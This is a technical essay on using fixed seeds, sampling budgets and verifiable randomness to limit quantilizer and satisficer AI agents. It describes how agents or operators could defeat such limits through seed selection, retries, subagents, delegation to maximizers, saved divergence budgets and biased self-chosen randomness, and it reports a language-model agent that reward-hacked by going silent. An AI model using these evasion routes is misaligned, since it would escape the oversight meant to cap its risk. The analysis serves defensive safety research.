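With a fixed seed, a task's output is drawn once and repeated on every attempt. That draw might have a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Among a million tasks with separately drawn seeds, about 100 will have harmful outputs. A user with a randomly chosen task from the million still faces a risk of one in 10,000, but a user who knows which tasks have harmful outputs can get one every time, and so can anyone that user tells. With fresh draws, a task that had produced a harmful output once would still have a one in 10,000 chance of doing so on the next attempt.

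Being able to repeat a harmful output matters most when the system acts in the world. If an agent's fixed action for some task is to delete a customer's records, each repetition may affect another customer. An attacker may need only one copy of a harmful text, so being able to repeat it matters less.

Computer scientists distinguish between opponents who fix all their inputs in advance and adaptive opponents, who choose each input after seeing earlier outputs. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) illustrates the difference with a computer that keeps one of two memory pages in a fast cache. Whenever a request misses the cache, the computer picks at random which page to hold next. An opponent who sees these choices can make every request miss by asking for the page that isn't in the cache, while one who can't see them has only a 1/2^n chance of making all n requests miss. *Dense Language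 Generation Made Simple* (2026) states more generally that randomization helps only if the opponent can't react to the random choices.

The risk budget in the previous section allowed for such reactions because each draw used fresh randomness, so earlier outputs didn't help a user predict the next one. When many requests share a seed, earlier outputs can help a user predict later ones. *Tight Bounds on the Cost of Adaptivity for the Meyerson Sketch* (2026) warns that the assumption that inputs are independent of the randomness can be too strong when people use an algorithm repeatedly and see its past outputs.

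An attacker can exploit a fixed seed without seeing it, by observing the outputs. In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, Woodruff and Zhou (2026) describe a method that estimates the size of a long list of numbers by assigning each position a random plus or minus sign, drawn once and reused. An attacker who never sees the signs can try adding one item at a time and keep only those that noticeably raise the estimate. For a list of n positions, the estimate ends up too high by a factor that grows like the square root of n. Someone who edits a prompt and keeps each edit that moves the output in the desired direction is running a similar search against a fixed seed.

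A user can break the same guarantees without intending any harm. Woodruff and Zhou stress that ordinary feedback can do this, as when people refine database queries in response to earlier answers. A user who keeps revising a request until the answer looks right may be exploiting errors in their own judgment without realizing it.

Freezing a quantilizer's seed makes its outputs deterministic but doesn't make it robust to adaptive users. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) calls deterministic algorithms inherently robust because those algorithms are correct on every possible input. A quantilizer with a frozen seed is safe on most inputs but harmful on a few, and adaptive users can look for those few.

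### Choosing a seed amounts to choosing a draw

A selector who can try S seeds and keep one has S draws, so the n/q bound applies with n = S and the density ratio can reach S/q. Researchers often measure selection in bits, where each bit doubles the largest possible density ratio. Choosing among S seeds adds up to log2(S) bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 applies about 6.6 bits, and a choice among 1,024 seeds can add ten more. If a harmful action has a one in 10,000 chance per draw, a selector who wants it has about a 9.7% chance of getting it from 1,024 seeds.

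Seeds often have 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values. If they behave like independent draws, about 430,000 of them produce that harmful action, so a selector that can choose any seed will eventually find one.

A pseudorandom generator can produce a long list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one in 2^n of them will rank in the top 2^−n by estimated utility, so the first one that does will probably appear within a few times 2^n entries, and its position can be written in slightly more than n bits. An optimizer that can output only about that many bits can therefore score as well as a quantilizer with q = 2^−n by outputting this position. For q = 0.01, it needs roughly seven bits plus a constant.

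The argument shows only that a quantilizer and a powerful optimizer with short messages have similar scores. This isn't enough reason to reject quantilizers, even though few people would trust such an optimizer just because its messages are short. An optimizer that can use its bits in any way might name an action that no careful person would ever take, whereas a quantilizer can't take it at all. If the bits can only pick an entry from a random list, the density ratio can't exceed the length of the list. The argument is most useful as a warning about seeds, because a few freely chosen bits can undo the caution that a random draw provides.

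Experiments show the effect in image generators, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, note that each starting noise leads to one fixed image if the model adds no further noise, so searching over starting noises is best-of-n sampling. Their searches raised scores substantially. When they used image classifiers as scorers, more search also made the images much less varied. They call this "verifier hacking" and compare it to reward hacking.

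*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) likewise used settings in which all randomness came from the seed. With the model Stable Diffusion 1.5, keeping the best of four seeds raised the human rating for how well images matched the prompt from 0.431 to 0.594. The paper's pruning method started eight seeds, dropped four a quarter of the way through, dropped two more at the halfway point and finished the remaining two. It used as much computation as generating four full images and reached 0.624. An operator who counted finished images would see two draws, although the selector had chosen among eight.

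An operator can also select a seed in good faith. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) describes research on searching large pools of seeds for those that produce consistently good images. An operator might test 1,000 seeds on sample tasks and use the best one for the whole service, which could make any particular pattern of outputs across the service up to 1,000 times as likely. Choosing the best of 1,000 seeds separately for each task would be worse, because these increases multiply when a harm requires several actions together. Users would need some public proof that the operator hadn't tried several seeds first.

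Having too few seeds can make a rare harmful output more likely, even if nobody selects among the seeds. If a system has only 1,000 possible seeds, a harmful output that should have a probability of one in 10,000 for a given request will instead have a probability of either zero or at least one in 1,000. A system can end up with too few seeds by accident when a language model writes its own code for making a random choice. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that such code typically sets no seed, and warns that the samples may then start from a small set of values.

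### Seeds for everyone, for each user or for each request

Setting a seed once when a server starts doesn't make repeated requests return the same output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that every random choice advances the generator, so the same prompt can get a different answer the next time. To repeat a draw, the system has to reset the generator to the same state before each request, and the hardware has to reproduce the computation exactly.

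If the operator does this, it must still decide which seed each request gets. It could use one seed for everyone, give each user a separate seed, or compute the seed from the text of the request with a secret key. The last option uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

| Design | Reworded request | New account | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed for everyone | May give a new output, possibly related to the old one | Same output | May change the output for everyone |
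| One seed per user | May give a new output, possibly related to the old one | New draw | May change the output for every user |
| Seed computed from the request with a secret key | New draw, practically independent | Same output, unless the account is part of the calculation | May change the output, even with the same key |

Using the same seed for everyone makes extra accounts useless, but it is the option most vulnerable to a leak. Someone who knows the seed and has a copy of the model can test unlimited wordings privately, without using the operator's budget or appearing in its logs. A harmful request that works for one person also works for everyone else.

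Giving each user a separate seed stops that kind of sharing, because a request that produces a harmful output for one user will probably produce a harmless one for the next. But a user can get another draw by opening a new account, so this design is only as strong as the operator's control over who can open accounts.

The theory of Bloom filters closely parallels that of keyed seeds. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, such as a list of approved email senders. To save memory, it allows a small probability ε that an outsider is reported as belonging to the set. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, point out that a spammer could send test messages to their own account, learn which addresses pass and use that to find many more. They prove that scrambling every input with a secret key prevents this. Even after many adaptive queries, an attacker's next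 new address passes with a probability of at most about ε. The proof assumes that the attacker has limited computing power and that the key stays secret, but it holds even if the rest of the filter's memory leaks.

The guarantee covers only addresses that the attacker hasn't tried before. With a quantilizer, a secret key stops users from predicting which wording will produce a harmful output, but each new wording still has a one in 10,000 chance of producing one. A request with ten places where either of two synonyms would fit has 1,024 wordings, and trying them all is equivalent to 1,024 redraws. The operator must therefore count every distinct wording toward the sampling budget and can leave out only exact repeats.

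To close this gap, the operator could reduce each request to a description of the underlying task and compute the seed from that description. Two requests to book the same flight would then get the same draw. The system has to decide which differences between requests matter, and it can ignore too many or too few. If it ignores the travel date, it may book the wrong day. If it treats polite wording as part of the task, the user can get a new draw by adding "please". No proof settles which differences matter, because that depends on what people mean.

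The operator should also compute the seed from the whole request. Some methods for watermarking AI text use a secret key and the last few words to generate the random numbers that select the next word. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) proves that the resulting key values must eventually repeat, because there are only finitely many, and shows how repeats can bias the output. If a quantilizer used such a scheme, requests with little in common could share some of their random numbers.

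A model update gives users a new draw under all three designs, because the changed model can produce a different output from the same seed. If the operator updates the model every week, a user can get up to 52 draws a year from the same prompt. The operator could prevent this by storing the first output and returning it after each update, much as Jin and colleagues' system saves its noisy answers. However, this would also preserve mistakes that the update was meant to fix.

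Operators need a procedure for repairing known harmful outputs in any case. *Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem* (Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2017) shows that an attacker can push an ordinary filter's error rate toward 100% by repeating one known error. The paper presents a filter that corrects each error once it is discovered, and it proves that the error probability stays at most ε for every query, whatever the earlier answers were. The system finds these errors without extra work because it already checks every positive answer against the full list. An AI operator has no such list of harms and would have to rely partly on reports. If a report triggers a new draw, a user can get a redraw by reporting a harmless output. Refusing the task after a report avoids this, but a malicious user could then block tasks that other people need.

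### One seed for a million copies

Suppose a million copies of an agent receive the same task, and each draw has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure. If the draws are independent, about 100 copies fail, almost always between 70 and 130. If all the copies share one seed, all million fail with probability one in 10,000, and otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is 100 in both cases.

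Bender and colleagues describe the same pattern in filters. If someone picks a query at random and repeats it n times, all n answers are wrong with probability ε. The expected number of errors is still εn, but there is no guarantee that the actual number will be close to it.

The better arrangement depends on the harm. If each failure loses one customer's order, independent draws are better, because a hundred scattered losses are routine but a million at once could ruin the company. If a single failure would be an irreversible catastrophe, the shared seed is much safer, because it keeps the chance of any failure at one in 10,000, while independent draws make at least one practically certain. Both arrangements would use the same amount of the shared risk budget.

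Independent draws also let an operator who releases copies gradually treat the first failure, which comes after about 10,000 draws on average, as a warning and stop before most copies have acted. With a shared seed, the operator can run one copy in a test environment and see what all the others will do, provided that the test matches the real task exactly. This is useful if the operator only rejects harmful outputs, but an operator who changes the seed whenever the result looks mediocre is again choosing among draws.

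As an intermediate arrangement, the operator can divide the million copies into 1,000 groups of 1,000 and give each group its own seed. The chance of any failure is then about 9.5%, and a failure would usually involve one group. In practice, copies rarely face identical inputs, so a shared seed wouldn't make them all act alike. The operator would have to estimate how strongly their failures are linked, and the 1/q bound doesn't measure that.

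## How an agent could defeat limits on its own draws

Fixed seeds and sampling budgets are easiest to enforce when someone other than the agent selects among the draws. An agent can also select among its own draws, and it has options that users lack. It might hand its task to an optimizer, save its allowance for one large departure from the base distribution, retry until a result passes some test, or make the random choice itself. Researchers have observed a trained language model using a fixed allowance on a bad strategy, and models choosing very unevenly when asked to pick at random. The evidence for the other two options consists of proofs and arguments.

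### Handing the task to a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considers a satisficer that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a target. Suppose it has a complicated plan that reaches the target. It could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer with the same utility function, because a maximizer would achieve at least as much expected utility unless others penalized it for being one. If the satisficer can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than carrying out the plan. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless designers manage to forbid every way of becoming one.

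A comment under the post describes a case where conversion is the only acceptable choice. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected winnings are 8.5, below her target. A maximizer would refuse the nine and get ten, for an average of nine. Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer or, as another commenter pointed out, by choosing a strategy for the whole game in advance.

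Such cases are contrived, and in general the argument proves less than the post's title suggests. Becoming a maximizer would meet the satisficer's threshold, but many ordinary plans may meet it too, and commenters objected that the definition doesn't specify which of these the satisficer picks. It has no reason to either prefer or avoid becoming a maximizer. A randomized satisficer chooses by random draw, so the danger depends on how likely it is to draw a plan that makes it a maximizer.

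An agent can also get around any limit on draws by delegating to a maximizer. The counter records only one draw, however many options the maximizer then searches. The agent doesn't have to change itself to do this, because it could build a separate maximizer, which might keep running after the original task is finished.

MIRI's reply is that a quantilizer rarely delegates if its base distribution makes delegation rare, but careful people often hand work to colleagues, optimization software and AI systems. If they start a powerful AI agent for 1% of tasks, the bound at q = 0.01 no longer limits how often the quantilizer does so. A usable base distribution would have to separate harmless delegation, such as running a route planner, from launching an open-ended optimizer, which may be hard because both amount to running a program.

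Even rare delegation may be too much in a large deployment, because a single maximizer may keep running after the limits have stopped the system that started it. An agent that draws each step separately could also assemble a maximizer from steps that look routine, such as renting a server and copying a script. The density ratios of those steps multiply.

### When most goals favor keeping options open

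Another argument concerns decision rules whose goals designers can change. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) call a rule retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Their simplest example has three outcomes from Pac-Man: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

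A maximizer survives under four of the six assignments. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives under the two assignments where death is worth 0, and survives half the time under the other four. Averaged over all six, both agents survive two-thirds of the time, as does an agent that picks an outcome blindly, because two of the three outcomes involve staying alive.

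The general theorem applies when a large set of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller one, meaning roughly that one can swap utilities between the smaller set and n different parts of the larger. Among all the ways of rearranging a utility function's values across the outcomes, those that make the larger set more likely outnumber those that make the smaller set more likely by at least n to one. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximizing, satisficing, quantilizing and keeping the best of k random draws. Agents that stay active and keep their options open can usually reach more outcomes, which is roughly the paper's definition of power. An agent that can still draw has more options than one that has run out of draws, so by analogy most goals might favor getting around a sampling budget.

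The proof for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, and its result can fail with a trusted one. If the base distribution gives the option-preserving outcomes a total probability of 2%, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 reaches them at most 4% of the time, no matter how its designers rearrange the utilities. The theorem is therefore more worrying for satisficers that rely on a score alone.

The result also gives no probability that a particular system will seek power. "Most" refers to rearrangements of a utility function, and designers don't pick goals by shuffling them. The larger set may also be only slightly more likely than the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli note that the result isn't a concern if the system's goals match human interests, and doesn't apply if nobody can retarget the system. The system must also be capable enough for a change of reward to redirect it. They point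 out that DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of reward could have sent it elsewhere. They speculate that better training methods will produce more retargetable agents, but they don't measure power-seeking in trained systems.

### Saving an allowance for a novel event

A quantilizer's base distribution will usually be a model trained to predict careful people, since nobody has the true distribution. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that seek reward while keeping their total KL divergence from such a model within a lifetime budget. The paper shows that this budget may be a weak constraint even if the people the model predicts are perfectly safe.

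Training mainly penalizes a model for giving too little probability to things people do. If people never take some action and the model gives it one chance in 1,000, training barely penalizes the model. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, yet occasionally does something the people never would.

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions by combining all possible programs and halves a program's initial weight for each additional bit of length. Suppose that an event E happens for the first time. The theorem says that some policy then gets close to the highest expected reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays below Δ bits, where

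Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(s)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. U is the agent's utility function, which is short if it just adds up rewards. The number s tells a search program when it has found a good enough policy, and d is a constant for the remaining code. The proof builds the policy's "alibi" inside the imitator:

1. Take any program that predicts what people do. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens and then acts like a near-optimal reward-seeker.
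2. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits, so the imitator initially gives the second program at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
3. Both programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data changes this ratio.
4. When E happens, the altered programs together hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeker gives it.

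More training data helps little. It only rules out simple events that have already happened as candidates for E, and E can be as ordinary as reaching the billionth time step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent that can wait can imitate people until such an event without using any of its budget, then use it all at once. This is a reason not to let unused risk budget carry over.

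The theorem shows that such a policy exists. The policy would cause harm only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behavior, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and the agent can find that behavior. The paper describes both conditions as plausible for advanced agents.

The size of Δ matters a lot, and no general method can compute it. A program of just 125 characters takes 1,000 bits at eight bits per character, while a single draw at q = 0.01 applies only about 6.6 bits. The danger the theorem describes therefore seems small for one draw over whole policies. But an agent that draws each step separately at q = 0.01 adds about 6.6 bits per step and reaches 1,000 bits after 151 steps.

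### Average divergence and the density ratio

Because KL divergence is an average, limiting it does little to limit rare actions. Suppose an agent imitates the model 99% of the time and otherwise takes an action that the model would take once in a billion times. Its divergence from the model is only about 0.15 nats (0.22 bits), but the action has become ten million times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take that action at most once in ten million times.

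A limit on the density ratio is stricter in this respect, but the theorem still applies. Step 4 of the proof covers every sequence of actions, so the reward-seeking policy also stays within any density-ratio limit of 2^Δ or more. Total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability instead of comparing ratios, is a worse measure to limit than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues show that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected reward, even when the imitation of trusted people is perfect.

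A shared risk budget can fail if the operator sets the base cost too low. If careful people would never seize control of a reward signal, an operator who studies those people will record a base cost of zero for that harm. But the draws come from an imitator of those people, which may give the harm a small positive probability in novel situations. The operator's running total would then be too low in those situations.

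### A language model that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of this argument on a version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, that was trained only to predict text. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the same Mixtral model played the student and served as the agent's base policy. After each student reply, a separate program rated from 0 to 1 how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received that rating as its reward. A conversation lasted 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers gave the agent a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and let it decide where to use it.

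The agent learned to send empty teacher messages. These tend to get empty replies, which the rating program scores as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty messages are unlikely under the base model at first, but once a conversation contains several, the model predicts more. Switching to silence therefore used up some of the agent's allowed divergence from the base model early on, but staying silent used almost none. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, the limit was too tight for that change, and the agent was silent only part of the time.

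GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of pairs and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, but the authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from real human behavior than its budget implied.

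The researchers then continued training with conversations of 512 tokens and the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence available per token. Silence was still about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and it was more frequent with 20. Switching used the same amount of divergence as before, but the agent had longer to benefit from it. An operator who monitored only divergence per token would have seen an apparent shift towards the base model's behavior.

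This is direct evidence that training can find a lasting departure from a base model that adds little KL divergence, and can use a fixed allowance to reach it. The evidence comes from seven training runs, but the researchers discarded one 10-nat run because its agent had learned to collect much less reward. They say the experiment supports only part of their theory, because it didn't test a novel event and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how well it earns reward. The budgets were also loose by a quantilizer's standards. One draw at q = 0.01 allows at most 4.6 nats, although an agent that draws each step at q = 0.1 can pass 10 nats on its fifth step.

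### Asking for help when the model is unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of models that still seem plausible given the data, and it gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

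As long as an accurate model of the trusted people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than those people would. With suitable settings, this holds at all times with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Any limit on the agent's KL divergence from the imitator then also holds for its divergence from the people. The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer that keeps each action's probability to at most 1/q times the imitator's, provided it too asks for help when the allowed probabilities don't add up to 1.

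Requests for help become rarer with experience, because the cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite total over an unlimited future. The decline can still be slow, with roughly one request per 100 steps after a million steps, for example. A larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a practical scale, so it has not been tested experimentally. An ensemble of models could approximate it, but the paper expresses reluctance to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out the possibility that matters.

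### Retries, subagents and unrecorded candidates

Software agents often retry for good reasons, such as a dropped network connection, a program that fails its tests, or an answer in the wrong format. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) used testing software that abandoned a run only after five consecutive retries without a valid answer. That loop was harmless, but it shows how ordinary code can turn one request into several draws.

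Suppose an agent keeps drawing until a result passes a test, and a share p of draws pass. The final result is then a random draw from those that pass, so an action can be up to 1/p times as likely as on a single draw. If q = 0.1 and one draw in 50 passes, the density ratio can reach 500. A counter that records only completed tasks would count all these draws as one. Nested loops multiply the number of draws. If a tool makes up to five attempts per call and the agent calls it up to ten times, the task can involve 50 draws.

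An agent can multiply its draws faster by starting subagents. If it starts ten and every subagent starts ten more, the second level has 100 subagents and the third has 1,000. If each subagent gets its own allowance of ten draws, the third level alone can make 10,000. These figures are a calculation and don't come from observing agents evade a limit. An operator can prevent this multiplication by taking every subagent's draws from its parent's allowance, but only for subagents that the operator can monitor. Fixed seeds offer limited protection, because the agent writes its subagents' instructions and changing their wording can produce a new draw.

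A model can also consider several options before it answers. Abaskohi and colleagues asked models for random numbers and collected both their final answers and the numbers in their reasoning. Qwen3.5-35B tended to repeat a single number as its answer, but its reasoning contained a much wider range. In samples of 20, numbers from its reasoning were consistent with the requested distribution on 47% of tasks, compared with 17% for its final answers. Two other models, Nemotron-3 Super and DeepSeek-V3.2, did worse when numbers from their reasoning were used, apparently because they kept returning to the same candidates.

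If the model's own choice is supposed to be the random draw, any candidate it considers and drops is a discarded draw that no outside counter records. The experiment shows that unreported candidates exist. It doesn't show that a model dropped them to get around a limit, and it can't detect candidates that never appear in the written reasoning.

### Agents that supply their own randomness

The easiest way to build a randomized satisficer from a language model is to give the model a list of acceptable options and ask it to pick one at random. The software draws each token at random from the model's predicted probabilities, but those probabilities may be far from the requested ones.

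*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* tested this with a security task in which a model is prompted to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who learns the model's habits will target the server it inspects least often. This attack succeeds 75% of the time against truly random inspections. Over 1,024 separate requests to each model, it would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server about 70% of the time and another about once in 1,000 requests.

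Broader tests found the same weakness. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that 11 models struggled to produce suitable random numbers from 15 probability distributions. Abaskohi and colleagues used 448 tasks, such as drawing a number from a named distribution or shuffling a short list. A model passed a task if its 100 answers differed from the correct distribution by no more than chance could plausibly explain. A conventional random number generator passed every task. The best language model, Nemotron-3 Super, passed 33%, while GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%. On the shuffling tasks, which most resemble a choice among acceptable options, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none. Newer models may do better.

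Such biases are almost impossible to detect from a single choice. With only two answers per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the tasks. An auditor who sees one draw from an agent can't tell whether it was random. Even if the agent takes some harmful option once in 1,000 draws instead of once in 10,000, the auditor has only a 0.1% chance of seeing it in that draw.

An uneven choice isn't necessarily harmful. If one of 1,000 acceptable options is harmful, a fair draw has a 0.1% chance of picking it, while a model that always picks the same option picks the harmful one either every time or never. But others can predict and influence an uneven choice. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* found that a model asked to choose among five game moves favored "up" with one ordering of the list and "left" and "right" with another. Whoever writes the list can therefore affect the draw, and in many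 systems that would be the agent itself. None of these tests shows a model steering a draw on purpose.

The cause may lie partly in the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the base version of OLMo-3 7B gave each digit a probability between about 6% and 14%, while the version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. But Abaskohi and colleagues found that three small models passed slightly more of the study's tasks after instruction training, so the effect may depend on the model and the test. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes token choices vary more, often helps but doesn't solve the problem.

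Asking the model to write its own seed first doesn't solve the problem either, because the seeds are biased too. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that random strings written by models favor certain characters, and it proposes reducing the bias by comparing two strings. This may make a cooperative model's choices more even, but an agent that wanted a particular result could still choose both strings to get it.

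Code tools have similar problems. In one test in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gemini models wrote reasonable code for a random choice, but the system that ran it kept returning the same results, possibly because it reset the seed each time. Telling the models to use the current time as a seed fixed this when they followed the instruction, but an agent that controls when the code runs could then influence the seed by choosing the moment.

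Models are much better at choosing randomly when the random number comes from outside. In the same paper, Qwen3 models received a prompt containing a random number between 0 and 1 and instructions to use it to choose from a list. Models with at least four billion parameters made choices consistent with an even distribution. Converting the number into a choice is a fixed calculation, so an operator can repeat it to check the agent's answer, provided that the agent had to settle its list of options before it saw the number.

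## Protocols that prove a single draw or record discarded ones

A random number from outside the agent prevents hidden selection only if nobody could choose the number and others can confirm that the agent used it on the first draw. Cryptographic protocols can meet both conditions. Operators that allow redraws can instead log every draw, and auditors can look for statistical signs of selection in the kept outputs. The evidence consists of protocols, a few proofs, and experiments on language models and agent software. Researchers built these tools for data audits, model services and agent logs, so applying them to AI systems that choose at random among acceptable options is an extrapolation.

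### From commitment to first draw

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, tackle a similar problem. The owner of a private dataset shows auditors a random sample, and the auditors suspect that the owner drew several samples and showed the best one. Their protocol, NoCherry, suggests these steps for a quantilizer:

1. The operator writes down the task, the model version, the base distribution, the utility estimate and q. It publishes a short fingerprint of this description, and independent servers sign receipts for it.
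2. A few seconds later, a public source that neither the operator nor the user controls releases a random value.
3. A fixed formula combines the random value with the fingerprint to give the seed.
4. The system computes its output from that seed.
5. A checker recomputes the seed and confirms that the output follows from it.

The fingerprint in step 1 is a cryptographic commitment. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. With a good hash function, nobody can find two files that produce the same string, so the operator can't swap in a different task later. But a hash alone doesn't hide a simple task. Someone who knows that the task concerns one of 1,000 loan applications could hash all 1,000 descriptions and see which one matches. To prevent this, the operator adds a long secret random string, called a salt, before hashing.

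The random value in step 2 comes from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. A prototype from NIST, the US standards agency, posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. It numbers and signs each value and includes the hash of the previous one, so even NIST can't rewrite an old value unnoticed. Users must still trust NIST not to choose or leak a value in advance. NoCherry instead uses drand, a network whose members jointly produce a value every three seconds. Nobody can predict or change a value unless at least a set number of members collude.

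Researchers already used a beacon this way in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026). They sealed their study plan and named a NIST beacon value that didn't exist yet. They then used 16 bits of that value to pick one of 65,536 possible random assignments.

A verifiable random function is another source of randomness, and it doesn't require waiting for a beacon. As Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues explain in *RFC 9381*, only the holder of a secret key can compute the function, but anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Each input has only one valid output under a given key, so an exact repeat of a task returns the first draw.

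This works only if the key stays secret and its holder doesn't help choose the inputs. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) that someone who knows the outputs in advance can try many inputs and submit the most favorable. An operator that holds the key and writes the tasks could do this. Feeding a later beacon value into the function along with the commitment prevents it, because the operator can no longer compute the draw early. Nobody else can compute the draw without the secret key.

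A fresh value for each task also avoids a problem with long-lived seeds. *A practical and provable technique to make randomized systems accountable* notes that a machine can prove its past random choices by disclosing its seed, but this also reveals its future choices. A machine allowed to pick a new seed after each check can pick one strategically.

Some systems derive the random value from the commitment alone, so the operator can change a detail, look at the result and try again. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured this attack on a system that uses random checks to verify a model's computations. With the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, an operator can make 10,000 attempts in about two minutes and will get a one-in-10,000 action more often than not. Attempts could be even faster with a quantilizer that has already scored its candidates,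 because only the final choice changes.

Hashing several participants' commitments together only partly prevents repeated draws. *VeriLLM* (2025) proves that the result is unpredictable if nobody computes it until all the commitments are in. A participant who posts last and can see the others' commitments could still try several of its own before posting one.

### Abandoned draws and second names

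The operator learns the result as soon as the beacon value appears. If it dislikes the result, it can blame a faulty server and register the task again, much as participants in Ethereum's public randomness can withhold their contributions. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect of repeated draws for a dataset of 1,000 items, ten of them bad. An honest 10% sample misses all the bad items 35% of the time, but an owner with five hidden attempts can find such a sample 88% of the time.

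The paper's remedy is to agree on a name for each audit in advance. An honest server signs only one commitment per name. The auditor requires receipts from a fixed set of servers and queries each one directly about what it registered, instead of relying on what the owner forwards. One honest server in the set is enough to prevent a second accepted draw. If the owner registers a commitment and then abandons it, the audit fails. The paper supports these claims with argument sketches rather than full proofs.

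The rule limits redraws only if new names are hard to get. For an AI system, the name could be a customer's order number, but a name that the agent invents would not limit redraws. Signing keys are easy to create, so Karamuk and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the system to tie each key to an accountable identity. In their planned deployment, each invited institution gets one node.

Strict rules also penalize honest failures. In tests with artificial delays of up to three seconds, 14 of 140 submissions failed to reach all three servers in time. An operator whose submission misses the deadline at one server cannot simply retry under a new name. A crash after registration is less of a problem for a quantilizer, because the system can recompute the same output from the same seed.

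### Checking an output against its model and seed

Step 5 is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware, or even on the same hardware under a different workload. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model that always took its top-scoring token gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs.

The method allows for small numerical differences. In the sampling procedure it checks, the seed determines a random number for each possible token. The software adds these numbers to the model's scores, scaled by the temperature setting, and picks the token with the highest total. The checker runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model, regenerates the random numbers and measures how far each served token's total falls below the highest total.

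In experiments on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the two smaller models, the checker could detect an incorrect seed after 100 to 500 tokens. For the largest, detection took up to a few thousand tokens when the checker had to allow for different hardware.

A quantilizer that picks one plan from a list may output far fewer tokens than this, so the final choice should be ordinary arithmetic that a checker can repeat exactly. The seeds that generate the candidates must also come from the beacon value, or the operator could regenerate the list until it contains plans the operator likes. Small numerical differences still leave some room for selection, because each token where two choices are close enough for either to pass doubles the number of versions the operator can choose from.

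The checker needs the model's weights and its exact sampling procedure. Outsiders can check open models this way, but the operator of a closed model would have to give a trusted auditor access. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check or reject.

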